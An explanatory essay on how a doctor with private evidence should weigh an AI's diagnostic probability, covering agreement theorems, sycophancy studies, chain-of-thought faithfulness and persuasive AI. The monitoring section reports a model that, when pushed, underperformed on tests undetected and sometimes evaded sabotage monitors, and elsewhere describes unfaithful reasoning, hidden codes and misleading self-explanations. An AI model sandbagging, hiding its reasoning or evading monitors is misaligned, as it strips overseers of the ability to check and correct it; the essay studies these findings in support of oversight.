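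## Giving the evidence to the AI

Once the doctor has recorded the sign, she can add it to the patient's file and ask the AI again instead of working out its meaning by herself. If the AI judges evidence better than she does, its new figure should be better than her own correction of the old one, and under Elga's rule, she should adopt it. But this works only if she can describe what she knows, and if the AI believes her and adjusts its estimate by the right amount. It would be easier if she and the AI could pool their evidence just by exchanging conclusions.

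### Exchanging conclusions

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved a theorem that makes this look possible. If two people have the same priors (the credences they would have before seeing any of the evidence) and their present credences in a claim are common knowledge, then those credences must be equal, even if the two people have seen quite different evidence. Something is common knowledge when both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

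The proof starts with all the situations that are still possible given what the doctor and the AI commonly know. If it is common knowledge that her credence in the disease is 60%, she has that credence in every one of these situations, so the prior she shares with the AI must make the disease 60% likely across all of them together. If it is also common knowledge that the AI's credence is 80%, then by the same reasoning that prior must make the disease 80% likely across the same situations. The prior can't give the disease two different probabilities across the same situations, so the two credences must be equal.

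Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin of unknown bias. One person has seen it land heads once and gives heads a probability of 2/3 on the next toss. The other has seen it land tails once and says 1/3. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. But someone who had seen three heads in four tosses would also say 2/3. If neither person knows how many tosses the other has seen, they may have to announce revised figures several times before they agree. The AI's 90% has the same defect, since the human can't tell from that figure how much evidence the AI has.

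Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis studied this back-and-forth process in 1982. They showed that if the number of possible situations is finite, the two people will agree after a finite number of rounds. A round can convey information even when nobody's figure changes. Suppose there are four equally common types of patient, an arrangement adapted from Aumann:

| Type | Disease | What the doctor finds | What the AI reads |
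|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Sign | Ordinary record |
| B | No | Sign | Ordinary record |
| C | No | No sign | Ordinary record |
| D | Yes | No sign | Unusual record |

The patient is type A. The doctor finds the sign and says 50%. The AI learns nothing from this, because she would also have said 50% without the sign. The AI reads an ordinary record and says 33%, from which the doctor learns that the patient is not type D. If she had found no sign, she would now know that the patient was type C and would drop to 0%. Instead she repeats 50%, so the AI can infer that she found the sign. It rules out type C and moves to 50% as well.

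For this process, Aumann assumes that both sides trust each other's reports, though he grants that people who respect each other may still suspect each other of systematic errors. Lederman (2015), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, points out that the proof also needs assumptions that the theorem doesn't state, such as common knowledge that the priors are the same and that each person updates on them correctly. A doctor doesn't know an AI's priors. If the AI learned from patients at another hospital, where the disease is much more common, she and the AI might disagree even after each had seen all of the other's evidence.

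### Agreement that leaves evidence unused

Even perfect reasoners can agree before they have pooled their evidence. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Alice and Bob each see one of two fair coins and estimate the probability that the coins differ. Alice sees heads, but Bob's coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, so she says 50%. Bob says 50% for the same reason. Each would have said 50% whichever way their own coin had landed, so neither learns anything from the other's estimate, and repeating the estimates wouldn't help. They agree, but their answer is no better than that of someone who has seen neither coin. If Alice told Bob that she saw heads, he would know whether the coins differ.

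The same applies to the drug that protects people with a certain gene variant and harms everyone else, if the AI knows only about the gene and the doctor knows only about the drug.

#### Protocols for imperfect reasoners

Computer scientists have recently designed versions of this exchange that don't require perfect Bayesians. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) begins with a doctor who notices things that are hard to encode for a model, such as how a patient reacts to touch. The model gives a prediction, the doctor replies with hers, and they continue until their predictions are close enough. They then learn the outcome and move on to the next patient.

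The protocol requires what the paper calls conversation calibration, instead of full rationality. For the doctor, this means that when the AI says 90% and she then replies 60%, the patient has the disease in 60% of those cases. The same must hold for every other pair of figures and in every round, and the AI must meet a matching condition. If both meet their conditions over a long series of patients, they agree in most cases, and the figures they settle on are more accurate on average than the ones either started with.

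The number of rounds has an upper limit of

1 / (ε² × δ)

where ε is the gap they will tolerate between their figures and δ is the share of cases in which they may fail to agree. For figures within ten percentage points of each other in nine cases out of ten, the limit is 1,000 rounds. Real conversations could be far shorter, but the guarantee alone would not reassure a busy doctor. The limit is lower, 1/(ε × δ), if they exchange recommended actions instead of probabilities and stop when each considers the other's recommendation nearly as good as its own. Doctors may also find it more natural to say "I would order a scan" than to state a probability.

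Collina and colleagues show how to turn any predictive model into one that approximately meets its half of the requirement. The doctor's half is harder, and the radiologists who treated an AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own would probably have failed to meet it. The guarantee also requires giving both the doctor and the model each patient's outcome, so it doesn't cover questions whose answers nobody learns.

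#### When agreement implies accuracy

The 2024 protocol improves on both starting points, but it can still stop at 50% in the two-coin case. The 2025 paper rules such cases out by adding a condition about a benchmark, which is a chosen set of rules that use both parties' evidence. Whenever some benchmark rule predicts better than a constant guess, at least one party must also be able to do so, if only slightly, using its own evidence alone.

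Suppose the doctor and the AI have agreed on 70% for a group of patients. Under this condition, if a benchmark rule could do better than saying 70% for all of them, then the doctor or the AI could also do a little better using only their own evidence, and so should not have agreed on 70%. So if both have made full use of their own evidence within the group, no benchmark rule does better than the figure they agreed on. The coin example doesn't meet the condition because a rule that uses both coins is always right, but either coin alone is no help.

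The condition holds when the benchmark consists of linear rules, in which each fact adds or subtracts a fixed amount regardless of the other facts. The demand formula with a public and a private feature was linear, so the participants could in principle have reached the right forecast by exchanging numbers. But they might have needed several exchanges. Collina and colleagues construct a linear case in which no formula that combines the two parties' first predictions does as well as the best rule on all the evidence.

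A doctor usually can't tell in advance whether her facts add up like this or interact like the coins. Sharing the facts she can state is safer than sharing only the conclusions she drew from them. The protocols are most useful for evidence she can't put into words.

### Reporting an adjustment

A person can also report how far her private evidence should move the AI's answer, without saying what the evidence is. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proved that this adjustment is a better input than a full forecast. The advantage grows with the random error people make in reading the public data and shrinks with the random error they make in reading their private information. It disappears if forecasters are perfectly consistent. Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

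In the earlier example, a forecaster's typical error fell from about 32 to 10 when she reported only an adjustment, because most of her error came from misreading the public feature. If her errors were instead 30 on the private feature and 10 on the public one, the total would fall only from about 32 to 30. Asking for adjustments therefore helps most when people accurately judge something the algorithm lacks but are erratic about everything else.

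The method also fails in the two-coin example. Alice's coin alone doesn't change the probability that the coins differ, so her honest adjustment is zero and she would report that she has nothing to add. Similarly, a doctor may leave out a fact that seems irrelevant but matters in combination with another. The adjustment also depends on the doctor's own judgement of what the sign means, and the AI may be better at judging that.

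### What a person cannot tell the AI

A nurse who sees that a patient is getting worse, but can't say how, can still report that she is worried. The hospital can learn from past patients how well nurses' worry predicts deterioration. If nurses worry about 40% of the patients who deteriorate within a day and 8% of those who don't, their worry has a likelihood ratio of 5. The AI should use a smaller ratio if the nurses are partly reacting to a pulse and temperature it already has.

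Confidential facts need a different approach. An assistant who has seen the chief executive's contract with a rival can't mention it, and even raising the estimated chance of a departure from 3% to 95% might give it away, since few other things could justify the change. She could ask the AI how likely a departure would be in each of a dozen hypothetical circumstances, including a signed contract, and use the answer for the one she knows to be real. This protects the secret only if the list doesn't suggest which circumstance that is.

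A person can't report evidence she hasn't noticed, but the AI may be able to help her notice it. She can ask it which findings would most change its estimate, then look for them. This uses the AI's better judgement before she has any private evidence, and it takes little effort when the examination is quick.

### What the AI has reason to believe

The AI knows about the sign only from a user's report, and users make mistakes, exaggerate and sometimes lie. Suppose, as before, that the sign appears in 10% of patients with the disease and 60% of those without it. Suppose also that half of users always report the sign correctly, while the rest type "sign present" or "sign absent" at random. The AI will then receive reports of the sign for 30% of patients with the disease and 55% of those without it. If it can't tell the two kinds of user apart, a report of the sign should lower its estimate from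 90% only to about 83%.

A careful doctor who knows she examined the patient properly should assign a probability of 60%. She would be wrong to adopt the AI's 83%, even though the AI hasn't made a mistake, because she now has another piece of private evidence, her knowledge of how well she examined the patient.

She can avoid the problem by asking the AI how likely the disease would be if this patient certainly had the sign. The AI can answer 60% without deciding whether to believe her, and she can then allow for the chance that she is wrong about the sign. If she would rather report the finding directly, she should say how she knows it, for example that she examined the patient twice and a colleague agreed.

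### Moving local knowledge to the centre

If the AI can learn what the doctor knows, a hospital may wonder why she should make the decision at all. Economists have asked the same question about firms. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that powerful AI weakens Hayek's case against central planning because it can record local knowledge that used to be tacit and inseparable from the person who had it, and because it lets decision-makers process far more information.

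In a workshop presentation, Hitzig and Brynjolfsson (2025) identify the principle behind the argument, which is that an organisation should keep knowledge and decisions in the same place. If a shop manager's knowledge of her customers moves into a system at headquarters, the authority to set stock levels should move there too. They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and find early evidence largely consistent with this. This evidence is hard to interpret because large firms can also afford more AI.

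The argument is persuasive for knowledge that stays useful. Once a system has learned how demand in one town responds to rain, headquarters no longer needs the manager to explain it. The argument is weaker for the facts that Hayek stressed, which arise in one place and soon go out of date. Someone still has to find out that the council will close the road tomorrow. Cameras and public notices will capture some of these facts, but when a doctor can detect a physical sign only by touch, the system won't have that information until she reports it.

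People may also report less if reporting means losing authority. A manager who expects to lose her discretion once the system has her information has a reason to withhold it, and a junior doctor has less reason to learn to find clinical signs if the hospital uses her only to collect observations. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves warn that centralisation could reduce the incentive to invest in human skill. AI can also move processing power away from headquarters, since a manager with a capable AI on her phone can use headquarters' data as easily as headquarters can use hers. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on their work, Goldfarb says that the framework appropriately highlights the possibility of centralisation, but this is a weaker claim than predicting that it will happen.

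### Whether the AI updates correctly

All of this, centralised or not, assumes that the AI gives a reported fact its proper weight. Current language models can do the arithmetic. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested them on made-up classes of proteins that produced measurements with set probabilities, so the models couldn't rely on memory. Models that answered without reasoning violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models computed the correct probabilities exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of evidence. When they could also run code, they closely approximated answers that have no exact formula.

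In those worlds the strength of the evidence followed from known probabilities. In the hospital, the AI has to judge how common the sign is among patients with and without the disease, and studies of tasks that call for this kind of judgement have found opposite errors. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that every model tested reacted more strongly to new experimental data than a rational Bayesian agent would, though it had to infer the models' beliefs from their written reasoning and choices. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that models discounted weak evidence when it arrived late and contradicted stronger earlier evidence. These models still deviated from Bayes' rule when the researchers told them to follow it.

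The order and length of a conversation may explain part of the difference. According to *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models' updates in strategic games started out approximately Bayesian but became less so, and smaller, as the games went on. A doctor who mentions the sign at the end of a long exchange, after the AI has committed to 90%, is asking under some of the worst conditions for getting it to update properly.

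#### Sycophancy and stubbornness

The doctor's opinion can also change the AI's answer. An opinion is sometimes evidence, so a model that responds to one isn't necessarily sycophantic. To distinguish sycophancy from reasonable updating, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, asked models for the probability of an outcome, for how likely a piece of evidence would be with and without that outcome, and for the probability of the outcome given the evidence. The last figure can be calculated from the others using Bayes' rule, so the researchers could check each model against its own answers. Even with no opinion in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini's stated probability typically differed from the calculated one by about 20 percentage points, and Claude Haiku 4.5's by about 27.

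They then added a sentence saying that the user believed the outcome would occur. Assuming they used natural logarithms, this multiplied the odds by about 1.2 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.5 for GPT-4o-mini and 3.2 for the smallest Llama model. An estimate of 60% would rise to 64%, 69% and 83% respectively. For GPT-4o-mini, about four fifths of the shift also appeared when the sentence attributed the belief to a named third person, so most of the shift did not depend on the belief being the user's.

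Such a shift can hide an error in the other direction. Stating the user's belief increased GPT-4o-mini's error by about 10 percentage points where it had already moved too far, and reduced the error by about as much where it had moved too little. Across all cases, the two effects nearly cancelled out. If a doctor says she doubts the diagnosis, an AI may therefore give her the right figure for a patient whose sign it underrates and a badly wrong figure for the next patient, whose sign it overrates.

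These models are small and fairly old, but newer ones show a similar pattern. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four recent models multiple-choice questions and added a claim that contradicted the model's answer. The model had been right and the claim wrong in half of the questions, and the reverse in the other half.

| Model | Adopted the user's claim | Adopted a credible source's claim |
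|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

By the usual measure, Opus 5 is much less sycophantic, but it also ignored most claims from sources such as textbooks and experts, including claims that would have corrected its mistakes. A doctor would have to worry that Sonnet 5 might adopt a careless guess and that Opus 5 might dismiss a good observation. The test is a limited guide to hospital use because the claims named an answer rather than reporting evidence for one, and it recorded only whether the model switched answers.

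Shapira and colleagues conclude that this kind of sycophancy is mostly a general tendency to update on whatever is in the prompt, which gives the user's word too much weight. Models were about as likely to adopt a user's false belief when told that only an independent grader would see the answer, which is hard to explain if they are just trying to please the user. The models followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. Most also responded almost as strongly to a user who said a lookup tool had returned an answer as to the tool itself, so a doctor who writes "the tests confirm" when she means "I suspect" may shift the AI's answer much more than her evidence justifies.

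This makes sycophancy hard to remove by instruction. Prompts that warned models against deferring to the user reduced that deference, but also made the models less willing to accept claims from reliable sources. The two declines were closely correlated (0.87 for the frontier models).

### How to ask

Leaving out the doctor's opinion is safer than including it and telling the AI to ignore it. She formed it from the record, which the AI reads better than she does, and from the sign, which she is about to report, so an AI that updates correctly would learn little from it. If she suspects her opinion reflects something she can't describe, she can add it later and see how much the figure changes.

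The same applies when she asks the AI for evidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers a chatbot that picks examples to fit the user's stated belief. A user who treats these examples as independent evidence is reasoning in a circle, and on average the examples bring her no closer to the truth. If the AI would have found three papers to support any view the doctor expressed, the papers have a likelihood ratio of 1.

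She should also start a new session, so that the AI doesn't have an earlier answer to defend or a long conversation to keep track of. She should give the AI the full record as well as the sign, so that it can judge the sign in the context of the whole case.

Before asking for a conclusion, she can ask how often patients with this record would show the sign if they had the disease, and how often if they didn't. If the AI answers 10% and 60%, she can multiply its original odds by one sixth, which gives a probability of 60%. If the AI then concludes 85%, it has contradicted itself, and she should ask why before relying on either figure. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) compares this kind of calculation with letting a model revise its forecast in words. In one version, the researchers withhold the current probability from the model when they ask about the evidence,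 so that this probability can't influence the likelihoods.

The calculation doesn't have to take the model's likelihoods at face value either. It can raise each ratio to a power α below 1, which weakens the ratio's effect:

new odds = old odds × (likelihood ratio)^α

With α at one half, the sign would lower the AI's estimate only to 79%. The result depends heavily on α, and the researchers chose theirs using the same questions they tested the method on, so a hospital would have to set its own α using data from past patients.

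If she has time for several new sessions, she can change one thing in each and compare the results. With the figures used here, an AI that updated correctly would answer as follows:

| What she adds to the record | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% |
| The sign is present | 60% |
| The sign is absent | 95% |
| The sign is present, and she doubts the diagnosis | About 60% |
| The sign is present, and she is sure of the diagnosis | About 60% |

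If the estimate falls whether she reports the sign as present or absent, the AI is reacting to the fact that she mentioned it. If the estimate falls to 45% when she expresses doubt and rises to 75% when she expresses confidence, her opinion is affecting it too much. A hospital could run these comparisons once on a few hundred old cases so that each doctor doesn't have to repeat them at the bedside.

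An AI can pass all of these checks and still be wrong about how common the sign is. To detect that error, the hospital needs to know which patients had the disease. It can add the sign to the files of past patients who showed it, run the AI again, and see whether about 60% of those now given a 60% chance of disease turned out to have it.

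## How opaque reasoning affects the case for deference

A hospital can test whether an AI responds correctly to a sign without knowing how the AI reaches its figures, because the test compares only inputs with outputs. The doctor would probably still like to know why the AI said 90%. If a colleague had given her that figure, she could ask for his reasons and check them for mistakes. She may not be able to do this with an AI because its reasoning is opaque, meaning she can't see it, can't trust the AI's account of it, or can't follow it.

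Users cannot always see how an AI system reached its answer. A program that reads scans may return only a number. Many language models work through a problem in writing before answering, in what is called a chain of thought, but the developer may show users only a summary. A model can also do much of its reasoning in internal calculations that are never put into words. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra uses a looped transformer, a design that passes text through the same layers of the network several times before producing the next word. The safety experts it quoted worried mainly that other companies would extend the technique until nobody could see a model's reasoning steps at all. Davies and Bearman (2026) point out in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design.

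An AI can also state reasons that didn't produce its conclusion. Suppose it cites the patient's scan and blood results, but would have given a 90% chance of disease whatever they showed, because nearly everyone the clinic refers has the disease. Showing the doctor more of the AI's written reasoning wouldn't help, because that reasoning is misleading.

Even reasoning that is accurate and fully visible may be too hard to follow. If an AI wrote a proof of 10 million lines, a person reading one line a second, day and night, would need nearly four months to finish it. Shorter texts can be difficult too, because models sometimes drift away from ordinary English. In a report on agents that had misbehaved, OpenAI printed plain-language "translations" beside extracts from their chains of thought.

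### Whether reliability is enough

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that doctors can be justified in believing an AI's results without following its reasoning. Their view, computational reliabilism, requires only that a reliable process produced the results. In their example, an AI calculates chemotherapy doses, and medical staff may trust a dose because the system gets most doses right. Developers can support the claim that a system is reliable by comparing its output with known answers and experimental data, and by checking that its results don't depend on an arbitrary choice in the model. The system's history and expert judgement also count as evidence.

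They also argue that transparency can't replace reliability. Suppose a second program explains a diagnosis of skin cancer by drawing a heatmap over a photograph of a mole, and the heatmap suggests that the first program relied on the mole's edge. The doctor has no reason yet to think this appealing picture shows what the first program did. The second program is opaque too, and using a third to explain it would only raise the same question.

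This is a good argument against taking explanations at face value, but an experiment can stop the regress. If the heatmap is right, altering the mole's edge in the photograph should change the diagnosis, and altering the skin around it shouldn't. People can come to trust an explanation as they would a diagnosis, by checking whether its predictions turn out to be correct.

In their reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of these arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. Common fears are that black boxes prevent accountability and make bias harder to detect. People may also want reasons so that they can understand the disease. Trusted instruments and experts' unexplained intuitions are useful test cases, since doctors rely on both without seeing any reasons.

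The use of medical instruments suggests that people can be responsible for relying on a result without knowing the reasons behind it. Durán and Jongsma point out that doctors use MRI scanners whose inner workings they can't fully explain, and are still responsible for how they use them. A doctor who relies on an AI can likewise answer for whether the hospital had tested it, whether it suited this patient, and what she did with the result. She would have to decide how to act on the result even if the AI were perfectly reliable. When an algorithm detects a raised risk of infection in a premature baby, one doctor may give antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both can say that they put safety first, and explaining the algorithm's reasoning wouldn't settle which of them is right.

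Errors are harder to detect without knowing a system's reasons, but knowing what makes the system go wrong can often be enough. A nurse can distrust a high thermometer reading from a patient who has just drunk hot tea because she knows that hot drinks can raise the reading, even if she doesn't know how the thermometer works. People have learned over a long time what makes thermometers go wrong, but they know much less about the causes of a new AI's errors.

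A good overall record can also hide a serious fault. Suppose an AI gets 950 of 1,000 diagnoses right, but 30 of its 50 mistakes are among the 50 patients with a rare blood type. It is right for only 40% of those patients, compared with about 98% of the others. A hospital that splits the record by blood type will find the problem without seeing the AI's reasoning. If nobody thinks to do this, a doctor who reads the AI's reasons might still notice that they make no sense for a patient with that blood type.

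Suppose an experienced radiologist says that a scan looks wrong but can't say why. If her hunches have usually been right, it is reasonable to order another test without an explanation, and it would be odd to demand one from an AI with a better record. But neither a hunch nor an unexplained 90% probability from an AI teaches her colleagues much about the disease. Someone who wants to understand the disease needs reasons, though a good record is often enough for judging whether a patient has it.

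### Whether the AI has already counted the sign

The radiologist can't explain her hunch, but she can answer questions about what she knew. A colleague can ask whether she knew that the patient had surgery last year. If she didn't, the surgery may explain what she saw. An AI that returns only a number can't answer such questions, which matters a great deal to someone with private evidence.

The sign the doctor observed should lower the AI's 90% estimate to 60% if the record gave no hint of it, but only to 87% if the AI had already used blood results that tend to go with it. She sees the same 90% in both cases, so she can't tell whether to make a large correction or almost none. As Lange warned, opacity also makes it easy to assume that the AI has already considered what she knows.

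She can often settle this by checking the AI's inputs instead of its reasoning. The likelihood ratio she needs is a fact about patients with this record, so it is the same whether the AI reached 90% through a careful argument or a calculation nobody could follow. She can make the full correction if the AI received nothing related to the sign, but should make the smaller one if it received the blood results.

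This assumes that the AI made good use of what it received. If it ignored the blood results, the 90% needs correcting for them as well as for the sign, and 87% would be wrong. To check, she can replace the abnormal blood results with normal ones in a copy of the record and run the AI again. If the figure falls to 75%, the AI was using the results. If it stays at 90%, either the AI ignored them or it got the same information from something else in the record. Deleting the results is less reliable than replacing them, because an AI may treat a missing test as evidence that an earlier doctor saw no need for one.

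Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of experiment for language models in *Would this change your answer?*. In 26 of 30 attempts, one model, Gemma-3-27B, misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code could produce. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min", although they weren't really a maximum and a minimum. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the model made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts.

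They also tested three tools designed to describe what happens inside a model. Another AI predicted, with and without the tools, whether a given edit would change the model's behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions, even though all three had helped uncover behaviours deliberately trained into models in earlier work. The tools often detected both the feature and the behaviour, but almost never showed that one caused the other. A doctor who can rerun the system may therefore learn more from changing one line of the record than from a tool that looks inside the model.

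An edit can alter several things at once, and some answers shift with small changes of wording for no apparent reason, so she should run each version several times. Editing also shows her only what the AI did with its inputs, so she still has to judge whether it was right to do so.

### Whether stated reasoning can be trusted

Reading the AI's chain of thought would be quicker than running experiments. The doctor might conclude that the AI used the blood results if its chain of thought discusses them, and that it didn't if they are never mentioned. Both conclusions depend on whether the chain of thought is faithful, meaning it reflects how the model reached its answer.

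Researchers often test whether a model's chain of thought is faithful by asking it a multiple-choice question, then asking again with a hint that suggests an answer. If the model switches to the suggested answer, the hint made the difference, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Anthropic used tests of this kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) and found that reasoning models often left out hints they had used.

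A model's reasoning text can be informative even if it often omits facts that influenced the answer, because a mention can be much stronger evidence than an omission. Suppose a model mentions 60% of the facts that influence its answer and 5% of those that don't. If the doctor starts with even odds that the AI used the blood results, finding them in the text has a likelihood ratio of 12 and raises her credence to 92%. Not finding them has a ratio of 0.4/0.95, or about 0.42, and lowers her credence only to 30%. Mentions would be weak evidence too if the model routinely listed every abnormal result, whether or not it mattered.

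Davies and Bearman distinguish three ways in which a chain of thought can be unfaithful, each of which calls for its own test:

- **Rationalisation.** The model has already settled on an answer and then produces plausible reasons for it. Planted hints can reveal this.
- **Scaffolding.** The model needs the extra computation that writing allows, but the words don't reflect that computation. Researchers can alter the text and see whether the model's performance suffers as it should.
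- **Hidden codes.** The choice or order of words carries information that an ordinary reader can't see. Researchers can paraphrase the text, keeping its apparent meaning, and see whether performance drops.

No single test detects all three, and Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer reports a full set of tests. They add that Anthropic's own audits consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, though less in its more powerful models.

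The evidence is more encouraging when researchers ask whether explanations are useful, instead of looking for failures. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other models then predicted how each one would answer for a similar patient, first without its explanation and then with it. If an AI changes its diagnosis when only the patient's age changes, for example, a faithful explanation should have mentioned age. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

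gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the proportion by which explanations reduced predictors' error rate. If accuracy rose from 70% without explanations to 79% with them, the gain would be 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that an outside observer lacks.

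But between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning every predictor who read them got the answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would avoid taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, the opposite of what its explanation would have led readers to predict.

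Because the AI's explanations are usually informative but sometimes badly wrong, the doctor can best use them as suggestions about what to test. If the AI cites the patient's age, she can change the age, rerun the system and see whether its answer changes. She should be more cautious when she can't rerun it.

#### Monitoring chains of thought

Safety researchers read chains of thought mainly to catch misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues, argues for this practice and calls it a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. A model that needs many steps to carry out a harmful plan may have to write some of them down, where monitors can spot them. Developers could lose this opportunity by changing how models reason, or by penalising models for what they write, which could teach them to hide harmful plans instead of abandoning them.

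OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could control its chain of thought better and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors during sabotage tasks. Monitorability declined at most output lengths, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

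These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, so they show what it can do more clearly than what it tends to do. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden codes, and Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol in OpenAI's tests. The trend also isn't uniform, as Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind found its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models but judged its chain of thought still legible and informative.

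Astra can also complete a much wider range of tasks without any chain of thought, which matters more to a doctor, since she isn't trying to catch a saboteur. Weighing a blood result against a scan takes far fewer steps than planning a sabotage, and a model that can do it without writing anything down may leave no trace of it in the text. As models improve, a fact's absence from the chain of thought will probably become even weaker evidence that the model didn't use it.

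### Whether explanations help people decide when to defer

Even a perfectly faithful explanation may not improve anyone's decisions. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that an explanation can't help an ideal reasoner who already has the AI's inputs and its prediction. If X stands for the inputs and any other facts the person has, Ŷ for the prediction, Z for the explanation, and R for the best average payoff that anyone could achieve with the information listed, then

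R(X, Ŷ and Z) = R(X and Ŷ)

An explanation of an AI's prediction is computed from the inputs and the prediction, so it can rearrange or simplify the information they contain but can't add to it. Anyone who expects explanations to help must therefore think people fail to use some of the information in front of them.

Real doctors do fail in this way, and they often don't meet the theorem's conditions. The doctor has had ten minutes with a record that the AI read in full. If the explanation cites blood results she hadn't seen, it gives her new information and alerts her that the sign may overlap with something the AI has used. A list of the AI's inputs could do the same.

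Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalysed two earlier studies to see when explanations had helped. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words raised it by 7, and the difference between the two could be due to chance. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from something other than the explanation's content, such as closer attention to the text. In the other study, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. People could already do this task well from the review alone, so the explanations had little to add.

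An explanation may help more if it points to what the person doesn't already know. Guo and colleagues tested this in the paper that compared radiologists' reports with AI models. They asked 421 people to estimate house prices, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. The researchers disguised two facts about each house as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so the AI could use them but people couldn't. Some participants saw a standard explanation, which listed how much each feature raised or lowered the AI's estimate. Others also saw highlights on the features that gave the AI information people lacked.

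| What participants saw with the AI's prediction | Fall in average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 6.0 |
| Standard explanation | 5.9 |
| Standard explanation with highlighting | 6.9 |

The standard explanation was no more helpful than the prediction alone, while highlighting added about one point. Another AI had less to add because it didn't receive the disguised features, and its highlighted explanation reduced error by only 5.3 points.

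In this experiment the AI had the extra information, whereas the doctor needs to know which of her own facts the AI lacks. The demand-forecasting experiment on feature transparency covered that situation and found a larger benefit. In both experiments, people gained from learning how the AI's information differed from their own. Showing people this difference is easier than explaining the AI's reasoning, because a hospital can list an AI's inputs even when nobody understands what it does with them.

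### When a good argument is weak evidence

Language models can argue for an answer as well as list the factors behind it. If the doctor says that the sign makes her doubt the diagnosis, the AI may reply with a fluent explanation of why some patients with the disease have the sign anyway. She then has to decide how much that argument should change her mind.

A convincing argument is evidence for a conclusion only if false conclusions are harder to argue for convincingly than true ones. Suppose a human colleague can make a convincing case for 70% of true claims and 20% of false ones. A convincing case from him has a likelihood ratio of 3.5 and raises a credence of 50% to 78%. If an AI can make a convincing case for 98% of true claims and 90% of false ones, the ratio is only about 1.09, and the same credence rises only to 52%. The AI's arguments are more persuasive than the colleague's, but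 a convincing argument from the AI is much weaker evidence that the claim is true.

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* applies this worry to AI that is far more persuasive than people but not reliably truthful. It argues that if such systems become common, people will have an undercutting defeater for many beliefs they form through argument. They would still find the conclusions compelling but could no longer rely on that feeling, just as the man who learns that a red light is shining on the widgets can no longer rely on their looking red.

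The first half of the condition already looks realistic. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and better than professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. But persuading someone to donate is different from persuading a doctor about a diagnosis, and the result doesn't show that AI argues equally well for true and false claims. The likelihood ratio depends on how persuasive AI is when arguing for true claims compared with false ones, so researchers would need to measure this separately for each kind of question.

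The AI's argument also doesn't change its track record. If 90% of patients like this one have the disease, the doctor should start from 90% whether or not the AI defends the figure well. She shouldn't go up to 97% because the defence was good, or ignore the sign because the AI explained it away elegantly. She can instead ask another session to argue that the sign rules the disease out. If that argument is just as convincing, neither deserves much weight.

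Some arguments remain useful because she can check their parts. If the AI claims that a drug the patient takes can cause the sign, she can look up the drug. Her confidence then rests on what she has found rather than on the AI's skill at arguing.

### Checking a proof

In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, regardless of how the proof was found. The proof can be valid even if the AI hid its reasoning or gave a false account of it, and even if the proof is far too long for a person to read. A mathematician who accepts the theorem after such a check is, strictly speaking, relying on the checker rather than deferring to the AI. The checker is a much simpler program, and people can test it on other proofs.

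She still has to check that the theorem in the computer is the one she cares about. Lean's natural numbers, for example, have no negative values, so subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0. Someone who overlooks this can write a statement that looks right but means something else, and the AI can then give a valid proof of it. Private evidence can't weaken a valid proof, but it can still matter here because a specialist may know that a definition leaves out an important case.

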